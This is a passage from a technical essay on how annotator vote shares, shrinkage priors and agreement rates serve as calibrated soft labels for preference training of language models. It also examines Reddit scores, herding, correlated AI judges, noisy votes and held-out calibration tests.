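This fits Kohli's results better than it first appears. On ChaosNLI, 30% smoothing achieved about 60% of the improvement in Brier score that 100 judgments per item produced, so in both studies most of the gain came from reducing overconfidence. The studies differ on whether vote shares help a model recognise contested items. In Kohli's experiments they clearly did, and temperature scaling couldn't replace them. In the cyberbullying study, the rank correlation between the model's confidence measure and human disagreement was about 0.12 whether the model had trained on vote shares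 or on majority labels, and its uncertainty was barely better than chance at detecting contested comments.

Noisy measurement explains part of this difference. In Kohli's tests on DICES, the entropy of five votes correlated at 0.50 to 0.55 with the entropy of the full set of votes. A model with a true correlation of 0.64 would therefore reach only about 0.3 when tested against five votes. The observed 0.12 is lower still, so disagreement about how severe an insult is may also be harder to predict from the text.

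Vote shares can hide disagreement too, if groups of people vote differently. In the irony dataset, most men and most women gave opposite answers on 26% of items. Training on vote shares improved the model's Brier score by 0.007 against men's answers and 0.005 against women's. But the model remained less accurate for women because it can give only one prediction per item. The gap in Brier score was 0.038, compared with 0.037 before. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of the combined share more precise, but it wouldn't show how each group voted.

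## The case that more votes cannot fix a biased vote

More votes make a vote share more precise, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose each vote favours the first response with probability p′, while the true preference probability is p. With n independent votes, the expected squared error of the vote share S is

$$\mathrm{E}\left[(S-p)^2\right]=(p'-p)^2+\frac{p'(1-p')}{n}.$$

Extra votes drive the variance, p′(1 − p′)/n, toward zero but leave the squared bias, (p′ − p)², unchanged. Sceptics doubt that p′ equals p and that votes are independent. Shrinking the vote share, training on raw votes and collecting many votes per pair all depend on the first assumption and usually on the second.

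### Reddit scores are not votes on a pair

The Reddit dataset SHP, which supplied the votes for VPO's main experiments, fits these assumptions poorly. Cho and colleagues use the net scores of two comments (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one) as the vote counts v₁ and v₂. But Reddit users vote on each comment separately. The same person can upvote both comments or see only one. A score of 15 could come from 14 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 114 upvotes and 100 downvotes.

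Even without downvotes, the share depends on how many people saw each comment. If 2,000 people see one comment, 200 see the other, and 10% of readers upvote each, the counts are 200 and 20. The first comment's share is 0.91, although readers liked both equally. Even with equal audiences, the share leaves out readers who don't vote. If 10% of readers upvote one comment and 5% upvote the other, the share is 0.67, but at least 85% of readers upvoted neither and might lean the other way. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only about 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view.

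The labels can become implausibly extreme. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, a user asks why the same shower water feels different on the head and the body. The top reply has a score of 6,018, and a short reply about the uneven distribution of nerves has 21. With one pseudo-count added to each side, the label for the top reply over the nerve reply is 0.996, which implies that only one person in 275 would prefer the nerve reply. Some of that gap probably comes from the top reply's larger audience.

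The Stanford team that built SHP tried to correct for unequal audiences. Older comments have had longer to collect votes, so the team kept a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the newer one. (One line of the dataset card reverses the timing, but this rule appears in both the introduction and the description of the data fields.) The team also required a score of at least 10 for the post and 2 for each comment, and left out edited posts and comments by moderators.

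The timing rule makes the label more likely to be correct, but it doesn't make the share accurate. A newer comment starts with a smaller audience, which lowers its share. Once it overtakes the older one, its audience may become larger, which would raise its share, because Reddit sorts comments by their votes and by default displays only the top 200 (Glenski and Weninger, 2016, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*). We can't tell from the final scores which effect was stronger.

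### Early votes influence later ones

Reddit users can also see a comment's score before they vote. The SHP dataset card warns that its labels may therefore differ from those that independent voters would give, and cites Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013). Their paper, *Social Influence Bias*, reports a five-month randomised experiment on a site similar to Reddit. Randomisation was necessary because a comment with a high early score might simply be a good comment.

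According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough upvotes to cancel them out. The upward effect appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, general news or humour.

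An early upvote could raise the final score by changing people's opinions or by changing who votes. Taylor (2013), one of the experimenters, reports in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that there was little evidence that the artificial votes attracted different kinds of voters. The artificial votes did change the proportion of upvotes within groups of users, so changed opinions were at least part of the cause.

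Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself and found the opposite asymmetry. They gave each of 96,486 randomly chosen comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote, and checked the scores four days later. An upvote did not significantly raise the average final score, while a downvote lowered it by 37.4%. Most comments received no other votes, so these averages depend heavily on a few popular ones.

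The sites' ranking systems may explain the difference. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by recency, so a vote could not move a comment up or down the page. On Reddit, one downvote may be enough to push a comment out of the 200 that readers see by default. Both experiments show that later votes depend on earlier ones, but neither provides a correction for SHP, because they measured the effect of one added vote and SHP scores reflect the whole sequence of votes.

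Large counts make this dependence look like strong evidence of a preference. Suppose two comments are equally good, but a lucky early upvote raises one's final score by 25%, so they finish at 1,250 and 1,000. The higher-scoring comment's share of the total is 0.56. If these were independent votes, the standard error would be about 0.01, and the counts would appear to rule out an even split. Adding one pseudo-count per side to shrink the estimate still leaves the label at 0.56.

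### The effective number of votes

Dependence between votes can also be expressed as a loss of information. Let r be the correlation between any two votes on the same pair. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances of p(1 − p) and n(n − 1) covariances of r p(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent votes, called the effective number:

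$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With a correlation of 0.1, 100 votes count as about 9. However many more arrive, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 10.

| Correlation | 3 votes | 10 votes | 100 votes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Agreement alone doesn't imply correlation in this sense, because independent voters will usually agree if 90% of the population prefers one response. The correlation measures agreement beyond what p alone would produce, for example when a visible score pushes everyone who votes on a pair in the same direction.

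A developer who knew r could replace n with the effective number of votes before shrinking. For a 75–25 vote with r = 0.1, this lowers the label from 0.75 to 0.71 when c = 1. But the developer can't estimate r from one set of votes on a pair, because a shared bias toward the first response affects the counts in the same way as a higher p. Measuring r requires separate groups to vote on the same pair without seeing each other's votes.

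When a model is trained on raw votes, the direction of these biases matters more than their size. The model can average out biases that vary randomly from pair to pair, as it does with sampling error, but if they consistently favour long answers or early comments, it learns to favour those too.

### Panels of AI judges

Correlation is a serious problem when language models vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on ChaosNLI, the sentence-pair dataset with 100 human judgments per item. It counted a model as wrong when the model disagreed with the human majority, measured how often the models were wrong together, and applied the formula above. The nine models were worth about two independent votes, and the panel did not perform meaningfully better than its best member.

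*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check labels for online shopping, found an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt. Together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family gave more information than adding a new prompt within the same family. This panel outperformed each of its members, unlike the nine-model panel.

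*RoPoLL* (2026) found that the average correlation among 13 judges on datasets for training chatbots was 0.49 on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. At those correlations, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.0 and 1.4 independent votes, respectively.

These figures don't translate directly into votes for estimating p. Judges may agree because one response is better, and several may "err" together on an item where the human majority was narrow. The formula also ignores any bias that all the judges share. If every model in a panel prefers longer answers than people do, the panel's vote share will be biased toward longer answers, whether the panel is equivalent to two independent votes or twenty.

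### AI scores and repeated AI votes

In VPO's experiments on UltraFeedback, the votes came from a single model, with each GPT-4 score s counted as 2ˢ votes. The share for two responses with scores s₁ and s₂ is then

$$\frac{2^{s_1}}{2^{s_1}+2^{s_2}}=\frac{1}{1+2^{-(s_1-s_2)}}=\sigma\big((s_1-s_2)\ln 2\big).$$

The share therefore depends only on the gap between the scores. Shrinkage noticeably changes the label only at the bottom of the scale, where scores of 2 and 1 become 4 and 2 votes, and the label falls from 0.67 to 0.63.

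The strength of the label comes from the choice of 2 as the base. Other bases would fit GPT-4's scores equally well and give different probabilities:

| Score gap | Base 1.5 | Base 2 | Base 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

A developer can't tell from the scores which column is closest to human preferences. To find out, they would need people's votes on at least some of the pairs.

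Another way to get counts from a single model is to ask it the same question many times. Li and colleagues tried this as a baseline for their trained judges. They had each untrained model reason about a pair and vote 10 or 30 times, then used the share of votes for each option as its predicted probability. Going from 10 to 30 votes lowered calibration error only from 0.140 to 0.137 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.217 to 0.208 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

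The error formula predicts this small gain. More votes give a more precise estimate of p′, the model's own probability of choosing a response, but they don't reduce the gap between p′ and p. We can use Li and colleagues' results to estimate how much error would remain with unlimited votes. If the repeats are independent, going from 10 votes to 30 removes two thirds of the sampling variance, so going from 30 to unlimited votes would reduce the squared error by half as much again. The table shows this extrapolation next to their measured squared errors.

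| Model | 10 votes | 30 votes | Unlimited votes (extrapolated) | One stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.107 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.192 | 0.184 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

For both models, asking once for a probability after some reasoning would be more accurate than any number of repeated votes. Rescaling helped Gemma even more. Li and colleagues rescaled its probabilities for the two possible verdicts with a single number fitted to other pairs, which cut the squared error from 0.116 to 0.084. Because the target votes again came from Gemini's personas, these results don't show how well either model matches people.

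### Careless votes

Human annotators make another kind of error when they misread a response or click the wrong button. Suppose each vote has a probability ε of being the opposite of what the person prefers. A recorded vote for the first response is then either a correct vote from someone who prefers it or a mistaken vote from someone who doesn't:

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

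With a 15% flip rate, a true preference of 0.9 appears as 0.78 and a true preference of 0.7 appears as 0.64. Even when everyone prefers the same response, the share settles at 0.85. The result is the same if 30% of votes are random clicks, since half of those will match the person's preference by chance.

More votes make the wrong value look more certain. After a 78–22 vote, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.69 to 0.85, which excludes the true value of 0.9. Shrinkage moves the label slightly further from 0.9, because it pulls toward one half, as flips do. With only a few votes, shrinkage may still help, since sampling error spreads the vote shares out more than flips compress them.

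If the flip rate is known, solving for p gives

$$p=\frac{p'-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This correction turns 0.78 back into 0.9, but it also magnifies sampling error. With ε = 0.15, the corrected share needs about twice as many votes to reach the same standard error as the uncorrected share, and a 3–0 vote gives a corrected share of 1.21, which is impossible for a probability. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* suggests applying the formula for p′ to the vote share to get a label when the noise is known. If the recorded votes already contain the flips, this adds the noise a second time and turns 0.78 into 0.70.

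### Error or disagreement?

The flip rate is rarely known and can't be estimated from vote counts. A recorded rate of 0.78 could mean that 78% prefer the first response and no votes are flipped, that 90% prefer it and 15% of votes are flipped, or that everyone prefers it and 22% are flipped. All three produce the same distribution of counts for any number of votes, so collecting more votes can't distinguish them.

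Votes on other pairs can at least set an upper limit on the flip rate, ε. If ε is the same for every pair, no pair can have a recorded rate above 1 − ε, so if one option in a pair got 970 of 1,000 votes, ε is at most about 3%. But careless votes may be more common on long or technical pairs than on easy pairs with near-unanimous votes.

Models of annotator reliability use additional information, such as who cast each vote and what a trained model predicts. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, assume that there is one collective preference for each pair and that every annotator reports it correctly with some probability η. Their method, LCPO, estimates η while it trains the language model. Let P be the model's current probability that the recorded winner is the collective favourite. The probability that the label is correct is then

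$$w=\frac{P\eta}{P\eta+(1-P)(1-\eta)}.$$

Training uses w as the soft label for the recorded winner, then sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels, and repeats. With η = 0.9, w is 0.9 if the model gives the recorded winner a probability P of 0.5, 0.5 if P is 0.1, and 0.16 if P is 0.02. In the last case, the soft label favours the response that the annotator rejected.

Cao and colleagues prove that these updates find the true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the collective preference and at least some pairs are not evenly split. The first of these conditions assumes most of what a developer wants to learn. Cao and colleagues tested the result by randomly flipping labels in copies of UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o's labels as the truth, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the real ones. The method assumes exactly this kind of error, so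 a minority with different tastes would have been a harder test. They acknowledge that such disagreement counts as noise when the aim is a single preference.

In the main experiments, the datasets didn't identify annotators, so LCPO estimated one reliability for all labels. It raised win rates with four training methods. For Mistral 7B trained with DPO, with a starting reliability of 0.9, the length-corrected win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5% to 35.5%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 12.4% to 14.7%. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate still rose by two to three points, but the Arena-Hard win rate did not rise. As with VPO, higher win rates don't show that the estimated probabilities came closer to p.

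The assumption of one collective preference suits questions with a right answer, but it works poorly for estimating how opinion is split. In Kohli's tests, for example, the older Dawid–Skene model turned contested items into near-certainties.

Asking the same people twice separates disagreement between people from inconsistency within them, which vote counts alone can't do, but it doesn't explain the inconsistency. Someone who has a firm preference and makes independent errors 15% of the time will give two different answers in about a quarter of cases. So will someone who makes no errors and sincerely picks one response on 85% of occasions.

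### Whether there is a preference to measure

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some of this inconsistency comes from people who have no preference at all. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They draw on survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later work found that people construct many preferences on the spot, so their choices change when a "90% survival rate" is reworded as a "10% mortality rate".

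They divide annotators' answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no underlying preference. A constructed preference is formed during the task from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a failure such as not reading the response. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, though that attitude may not be fully settled.

To look for these in practice, they searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, for cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. Ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 comparisons. They then examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about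 whether Kanye West is a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. These proportions come from cases chosen because the ratings conflicted, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also relied on judgments about content. For example, an erratic rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude largely because a greeting seems to offer nothing to have a preference about.

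PRISM's ratings also differ from votes on pairs, because someone who uses the top of the scale one day and the middle the next could still choose the same response from a pair both times. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

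Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. On three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about boron levels and automatic shutdowns. But whether two prompts are equivalent is debatable. In another pair, one prompt asks about the degrees Goldman Sachs executives hold, and the other asks where its chief executive went to university and what he or she studied.

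Annotators with below-average inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the others did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Adding more careless answers will not cancel the error if those answers lean in one direction.

But the result doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates almost every disturbing prompt near 100 can't be very inconsistent, so the scale's upper limit could explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Removing annotators also changes the population whose preferences the share is meant to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

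Their argument is strongest where answers depend on something a model shouldn't learn. If people with no preference choose at random, the share approaches 0.5, which is a reasonable label when nobody cares about the pair. If they tend to choose the response on the left, and the same response always appears there, the share might settle at 0.6. Randomising the positions for each annotator removes this bias, but collecting more votes in the original positions doesn't. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that someone who picks the same response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which can be a legitimate training target.

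Annotators can each answer consistently and still interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so their votes measure preferences about different things. Detecting this requires asking people how they understood the question, or comparing how different groups answer related items.

### Why a biased share may still beat a hard label

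Developers usually have to choose between imperfect labels, and a hard label has a larger bias of its own. With a flip rate of ε, a very large number of votes gives a share that is wrong by ε(2p − 1) when p is above one half. A hard label for the correct winner is wrong by 1 − p. The share is closer to p whenever

$$p<\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

With a 15% flip rate, the hard label is closer than the vote share to the true probability p once p exceeds about 0.88. At p = 0.7, the share is wrong by 0.06 and the hard label by 0.30. At p = 0.9, the share is wrong by 0.12 and the hard label by 0.10.

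The argument also applies to shares inflated by herding or unequal audiences. If a share is too high but still below 1, it is closer to p than a hard label of 1. For the two equally popular comments with audiences of 2,000 and 200, the share of 0.91 is far too high, but a hard label of 1 is even further from p.

SHP also provides some evidence that score gaps contain useful information. The Stanford team trained a model on cooking questions, using at most five pairs per post and only pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as high as the other. This model predicted the winner more accurately than one trained on more pairs, even on many of the closer test pairs. The team changed both the score threshold and the number of pairs per post, so the larger gaps may not explain all of the improvement.

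Evidence from finished chatbots is mixed. VPO's labels produced higher win rates than hard labels on Reddit data, though the difference did not always exceed the error. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* got better answers with soft labels from an AI judge than with hard labels, but only with a modified loss. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the same soft labels gave poor results when most of them were moderate.

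If the scores rank pairs correctly by strength of preference but exaggerate the probabilities, a developer could keep the scores and correct the scale. The developer would collect independent votes on a random sample of pairs, with scores hidden and positions randomised, and fit a curve from the score ratio to p. The curve would have few parameters, so one or two votes on each of a few thousand pairs might be enough. But it would work only for pairs whose scores are distorted in the same way. Herding varied by topic in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, so a curve fitted to cooking questions might give the wrong probabilities for legal advice.

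## Which prior fits the data, and how calibration can be tested

Even when every vote is an independent draw from the right population, a shrunk label is calibrated only if the prior matches how p varies across pairs. Using a pseudo-count of c = 10, for example, means assuming that about 95% of pairs have a p between 0.29 and 0.71. With few votes, the label depends largely on this assumption.

| Votes | c = 0.3 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
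|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 3–0 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 30–0 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

After 30 unanimous votes, the label is nearly the same whether c is 0.3 or 1. A c of 10 still lowers it to 0.80, because it adds 20 imaginary votes to the 30 real ones. Most paid datasets have only about three votes per pair, and the choice of c matters much more there. After three unanimous votes, the label is 0.92 if c is 0.3 and 0.57 if c is 10.

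### Estimating c from agreement between annotators

A developer can't observe p, but can observe how often annotators agree, which depends on how widely p varies. Two independent annotators agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², since they can both choose the first response or both choose the second. This is 0.5 for an evenly split pair and 0.82 for a pair with p = 0.9. The average over all pairs is the agreement rate:

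$$A=\mathrm{E}\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right]=\tfrac12+2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The second step assumes that p averages one half, which holds if the order of the two responses is random. A Beta prior with both parameters equal to c has variance 1/(4(2c + 1)). Substituting this and solving for c gives

$$A=\frac{c+1}{2c+1},\qquad c=\frac{1-A}{2A-1}.$$

| Agreement rate | c | Label after 1–0 | Label after 2–1 | Label after 3–0 |
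|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 10 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 63% | 1.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 67% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 73% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 81% | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

This approach, which statisticians call empirical Bayes, estimates the prior from the whole dataset and then uses it to shrink the estimate for each pair. In the earlier dataset with p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, annotators agree 55.3% of the time. This agreement rate gives c = 4.2, the value that calibrates the 3–0 label.

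The estimate needs only two votes on each pair in a sample. With 1,000 pairs and an agreement rate A of 67%, the 95% margin on A is about three percentage points, which puts c between 0.8 and 1.3. If a pair has more than two votes, the developer can compare each vote with every other vote on that pair. A 3–0 vote gives three comparisons that all agree, and a 2–1 vote gives one that agrees and two that don't.

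Agreement with the majority can't replace agreement between annotators in the formula, because each annotator's own vote helps form the majority. If the population is evenly divided on every pair, annotators agree with each other 50% of the time but side with the majority of three 75% of the time. Putting 75% into the formula would give c = 0.5, although every pair should be labeled 0.5.

For a single vote, the calibrated label is A itself, whatever the shape of the prior. Among pairs whose one vote went to the first response, the average p is the chance that another annotator would also choose the first response, and therefore agree. In symbols,

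$$\mathrm{E}[p\mid\text{vote for the first}]=\frac{\mathrm{E}[p^2]}{\mathrm{E}[p]}=2\,\mathrm{E}[p^2]=A.$$

A developer with one vote per pair can collect a second vote on a sample of pairs, measure the agreement rate A, and replace every 1 with A and every 0 with 1 − A. This is uniform label smoothing with ε = 1 − A. Cho and colleagues tried ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 for conservative DPO, which would be calibrated for single votes at agreement rates of 90% and 70%, respectively.

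### What published agreement figures imply

Few papers report A directly. Zhang and colleagues report Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. If the two answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so κ = 2A − 1 and c = (1 − κ)/(2κ). The two datasets would then have agreement rates of 63% and 69%, and c values of 1.4 and 0.8.

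These conversions are rough because Zhang and colleagues used a weighted kappa on graded answers, including ties. If one annotator answers "slightly better" and another "much better", that counts as a partial disagreement even when both chose the same response. Still, the figures suggest a c near 1 and are hard to reconcile with c = 10, which implies a kappa of only 0.05.

Filtering can badly distort the estimate of c. NVIDIA's filtering of HelpSteer2 raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. With the higher kappa, the same conversion would give a c of 0.07 instead of about 0.5, and a 3–0 vote would get a label of 0.98.

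The formula can also fail when votes include ties. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the votes of the two crowdworkers and two experts on each MultiPref pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, apparently with a tie counted as a third answer. Their 49.9% agreement is below the minimum of 50% for two options, so the formula gives a negative c.

If each expert independently declared a tie on 10% of pairs, they would have agreed on 60% of the pairs where both chose a winner, and c would be 1.9. If each declared a tie on 20%, agreement on the remaining pairs would be 72% and c would be 0.65. Anyone estimating c from these data must therefore first decide how to treat ties.

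*SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, had three annotators give each item one of four labels. All three agreed on 39.2% of items and exactly two agreed on 52.5%, so two annotators chosen at random agreed 56.7% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but the formula for c assumes two options, where guessing gives 50%, so applying it here would wrongly make the agreement look close to chance.

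The estimate also depends on whose votes the developer compares. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Each MultiPref pair has two expert votes and two crowdworker votes, so four of the six comparisons between votes match an expert with a crowdworker. A simple average over the six therefore gives comparisons between groups two thirds of the weight, but they should have half if the target population is an equal mixture of experts and crowdworkers.

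### When one prior does not fit

The agreement rate determines the variance of p but not the shape of its distribution. In the earlier case where every p is either 0.1 or 0.9, annotators agree 82% of the time, and the formula gives c = 0.28.

| Votes | Label at c = 0.28 | Average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2–1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 3–0 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The label for one vote is right, as it must be, and the label for a unanimous three is close, but the label for a 2–1 vote is far too low. Under a Beta prior, the dissenting vote counts as evidence of a close pair, but this dataset has no close pairs, and the dissenter is just one of the 10%.

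A single prior can also give miscalibrated labels if p varies more on some topics than on others. Suppose annotators agree 90% of the time on factual questions and 55% on matters of taste, and half the pairs are of each kind. The overall agreement rate is 72.5%, so the developer would use c = 0.61 and label a 3–0 vote 0.86. If each topic has its own Beta prior, the calibrated labels are 0.96 for factual questions and 0.63 for taste. Across all the 3–0 pairs, p averages 0.87, close to the 0.86 label, so an overall test would show almost no error.

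Zhang and colleagues found frequent disagreement on creative writing, where the choice often came down to personal taste. The causes of disagreement also varied by dataset. In the samples they classified, differences between two refusals to answer contributed to 20% of disagreements in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. A value of c estimated on one dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

One remedy is to estimate c separately for each topic, but this requires enough pairs in each. With 200 pairs, two votes on each and an agreement rate of 67%, the 95% range for c runs from about 0.6 to 2.0. The pairs also have to be grouped by something that affects agreement. Jha divided MultiPref pairs into thirds by the difference in quality between the two models that wrote the responses. Expert and crowdworker verdicts differed about equally often in each third (48%, 50% and 51%), so the quality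 difference would have been a poor basis for separate priors, at least for this kind of disagreement.

In their Reddit benchmark, Lin and Wei centre the prior for each comment on the upvote ratio of the whole post. A comment's estimated upvote share therefore shrinks toward that ratio, but the prior has the same strength for every post. This corrects for differences in how popular posts are, but not for differences in how much opinions about their comments vary.

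### VPO's test of c

Cho and colleagues chose c = 1 after training Pythia 2.8B on Reddit data with five values of c. The win rates below come from AlpacaFarm and have errors of about 1.5 percentage points. The last column gives the label for the pair with scores of 14 and 9.

| c | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Label for 14–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49.1% | 49.5% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 57.1% | 56.7% | 0.60 |
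| 10 | 53.1% | 53.0% | 0.56 |
| 30 | 48.3% | 48.3% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 50.5% | 49.8% | 0.51 |

At large values of c, the labels are so close to one half that the model has little to learn from them, and it performs about as well as the model it started from.

The result at c = 0.3 is much harder to explain. Increasing c from 0.3 to 1 raised the win rate by almost eight points, nearly four times the combined error, yet the label for the 14–9 pair moves by only 0.006. Small counts can't account for the jump, however common they are. The Stanford team kept only comments with a score of at least 2, so the smallest possible pair is 3–2, and the largest possible change in any label is 0.033, for a 7–2 pair that goes from 0.760 to 0.727.

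Ordinary DPO's 55.9% win rate on the same test is also hard to reconcile with the explanation that overconfident labels caused the low win rate at c = 0.3. The labels at c = 0.3 are slightly more extreme than those at c = 1, but DPO's hard labels are more extreme than both. If the explanation were right, DPO should have done worse than c = 0.3.

Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation. Cho and colleagues report one result for each c, and their errors probably leave out this variation. If chance can change the win rate by several points, the test can't identify the best c, and VDPO's lead of 1.1 points over DPO on this model is very little evidence that VDPO is better. If instead the model is this sensitive to tiny changes in its labels, we have no reason to expect the same c to be best for another model.

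Cho and colleagues also use the 57.1% at c = 1 as VDPO's result in the main comparison, so they picked the best of five settings on the same prompts they used to compare methods. That selection favours VDPO on Pythia. It affects their LLaMA results less, because they kept the same c for that model.

### Pseudo-counts in Kohli's experiments

Kohli tested pseudo-counts against human answers instead of win rates. The table gives the trained model's KL divergence from all 100 annotators' answers on ChaosNLI (lower is better). The columns show how many imaginary votes Kohli added to each of the three possible answers.

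| Annotators per item | None | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.173 | 0.209 |
| 5 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.154 | 0.176 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.145 |

The 0.137 in the last row is the result described earlier that nearly matches training with 100 annotators (0.136). The exact size of the gain is uncertain because every run in this experiment started from the same model seed. That seed did somewhat worse than usual on raw counts from ten annotators, scoring 0.150 against an average of 0.144 over five seeds.

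For three annotators, the lightest pseudo-count made almost no difference and the heaviest made the model much worse, even though shrinkage should help most when votes are fewest. If there are three possible answers and each gets a pseudo-count of α, the prior probability that two annotators agree is (α + 1)/(3α + 1). This is 67% for α = 1/3 but only 50% for α = 1. Annotators may simply disagree less on these items than the heavier prior implies.

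A prior that calibrated the labels perfectly might still be too heavy for training, which already averages out some of the sampling error. The pseudo-count that gives the best model, which Kohli's experiment measures, may therefore be smaller than the c calculated from the agreement rate to calibrate the labels.

### Testing labels on held-out votes

Calibration can be tested directly without knowing p for any pair. An evaluator can take pairs with several votes each, set aside one vote per pair at random, and compute the labels from the rest. The evaluator can then group the pairs by label and check what fraction of the held-out votes in each group went to the first response. If the labels are calibrated, about 80% of the held-out votes for pairs labelled 0.80 should favour the first response.

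One vote per pair is enough because the test averages over pairs. Let V be the held-out vote, 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. If it is independent of the other votes given p, its average among pairs with label q is also the average p:

$$\mathrm{E}[V\mid q]=\mathrm{E}[p\mid q].$$

Suppose 2,000 pairs have three remaining votes that all agree. If 80% of the held-out votes agree with them, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell c = 1, which predicts 80%, from c = 0.3 (92%) and c = 1.4 (76%).

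Labelling every pair 0.5 would pass this test, so a developer should also compare the labels' squared errors against held-out votes. Noise in those votes adds the same expected amount to the error of every set of labels, so the labels with the smallest average error are also the closest to p, apart from sampling error. A developer can choose c by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out votes.

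With enough pairs, the test can replace the prior. If 78% of held-out votes agree with a unanimous three, the calibrated label for a 3–0 vote is 0.78, and the developer can get the label for a 2–1 vote in the same way. This would work for the dataset in which every p is 0.1 or 0.9, where the Beta prior failed. Running the test separately on each topic would also reveal differences between topics.

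The held-out votes must not come from a selected group of pairs. In HelpSteer2, pairs with a fourth and fifth vote are ones on which the first three annotators strongly disagreed, so testing only on those pairs would make the labels look more overconfident than they are. A better test would compute labels from two of the first three votes and compare them with the third. Even this test can't detect a bias that the held-out votes share with the others, such as a habit of choosing the response on the left.

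### Calibrating a model with one annotation per item

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, used the same principle to correct the confidence of trained classifiers. They applied temperature scaling and set its single parameter, T, using majority labels, one randomly drawn annotation per item, or the full distribution of annotations.

The table gives the calibration error for the two datasets with human annotators. This error measures the gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and the chance that a randomly drawn annotator gives that answer.

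| Dataset and model | Majority labels | One annotation | All annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.29% | 1.45% | 1.51% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.48% | 0.81% | 0.85% |
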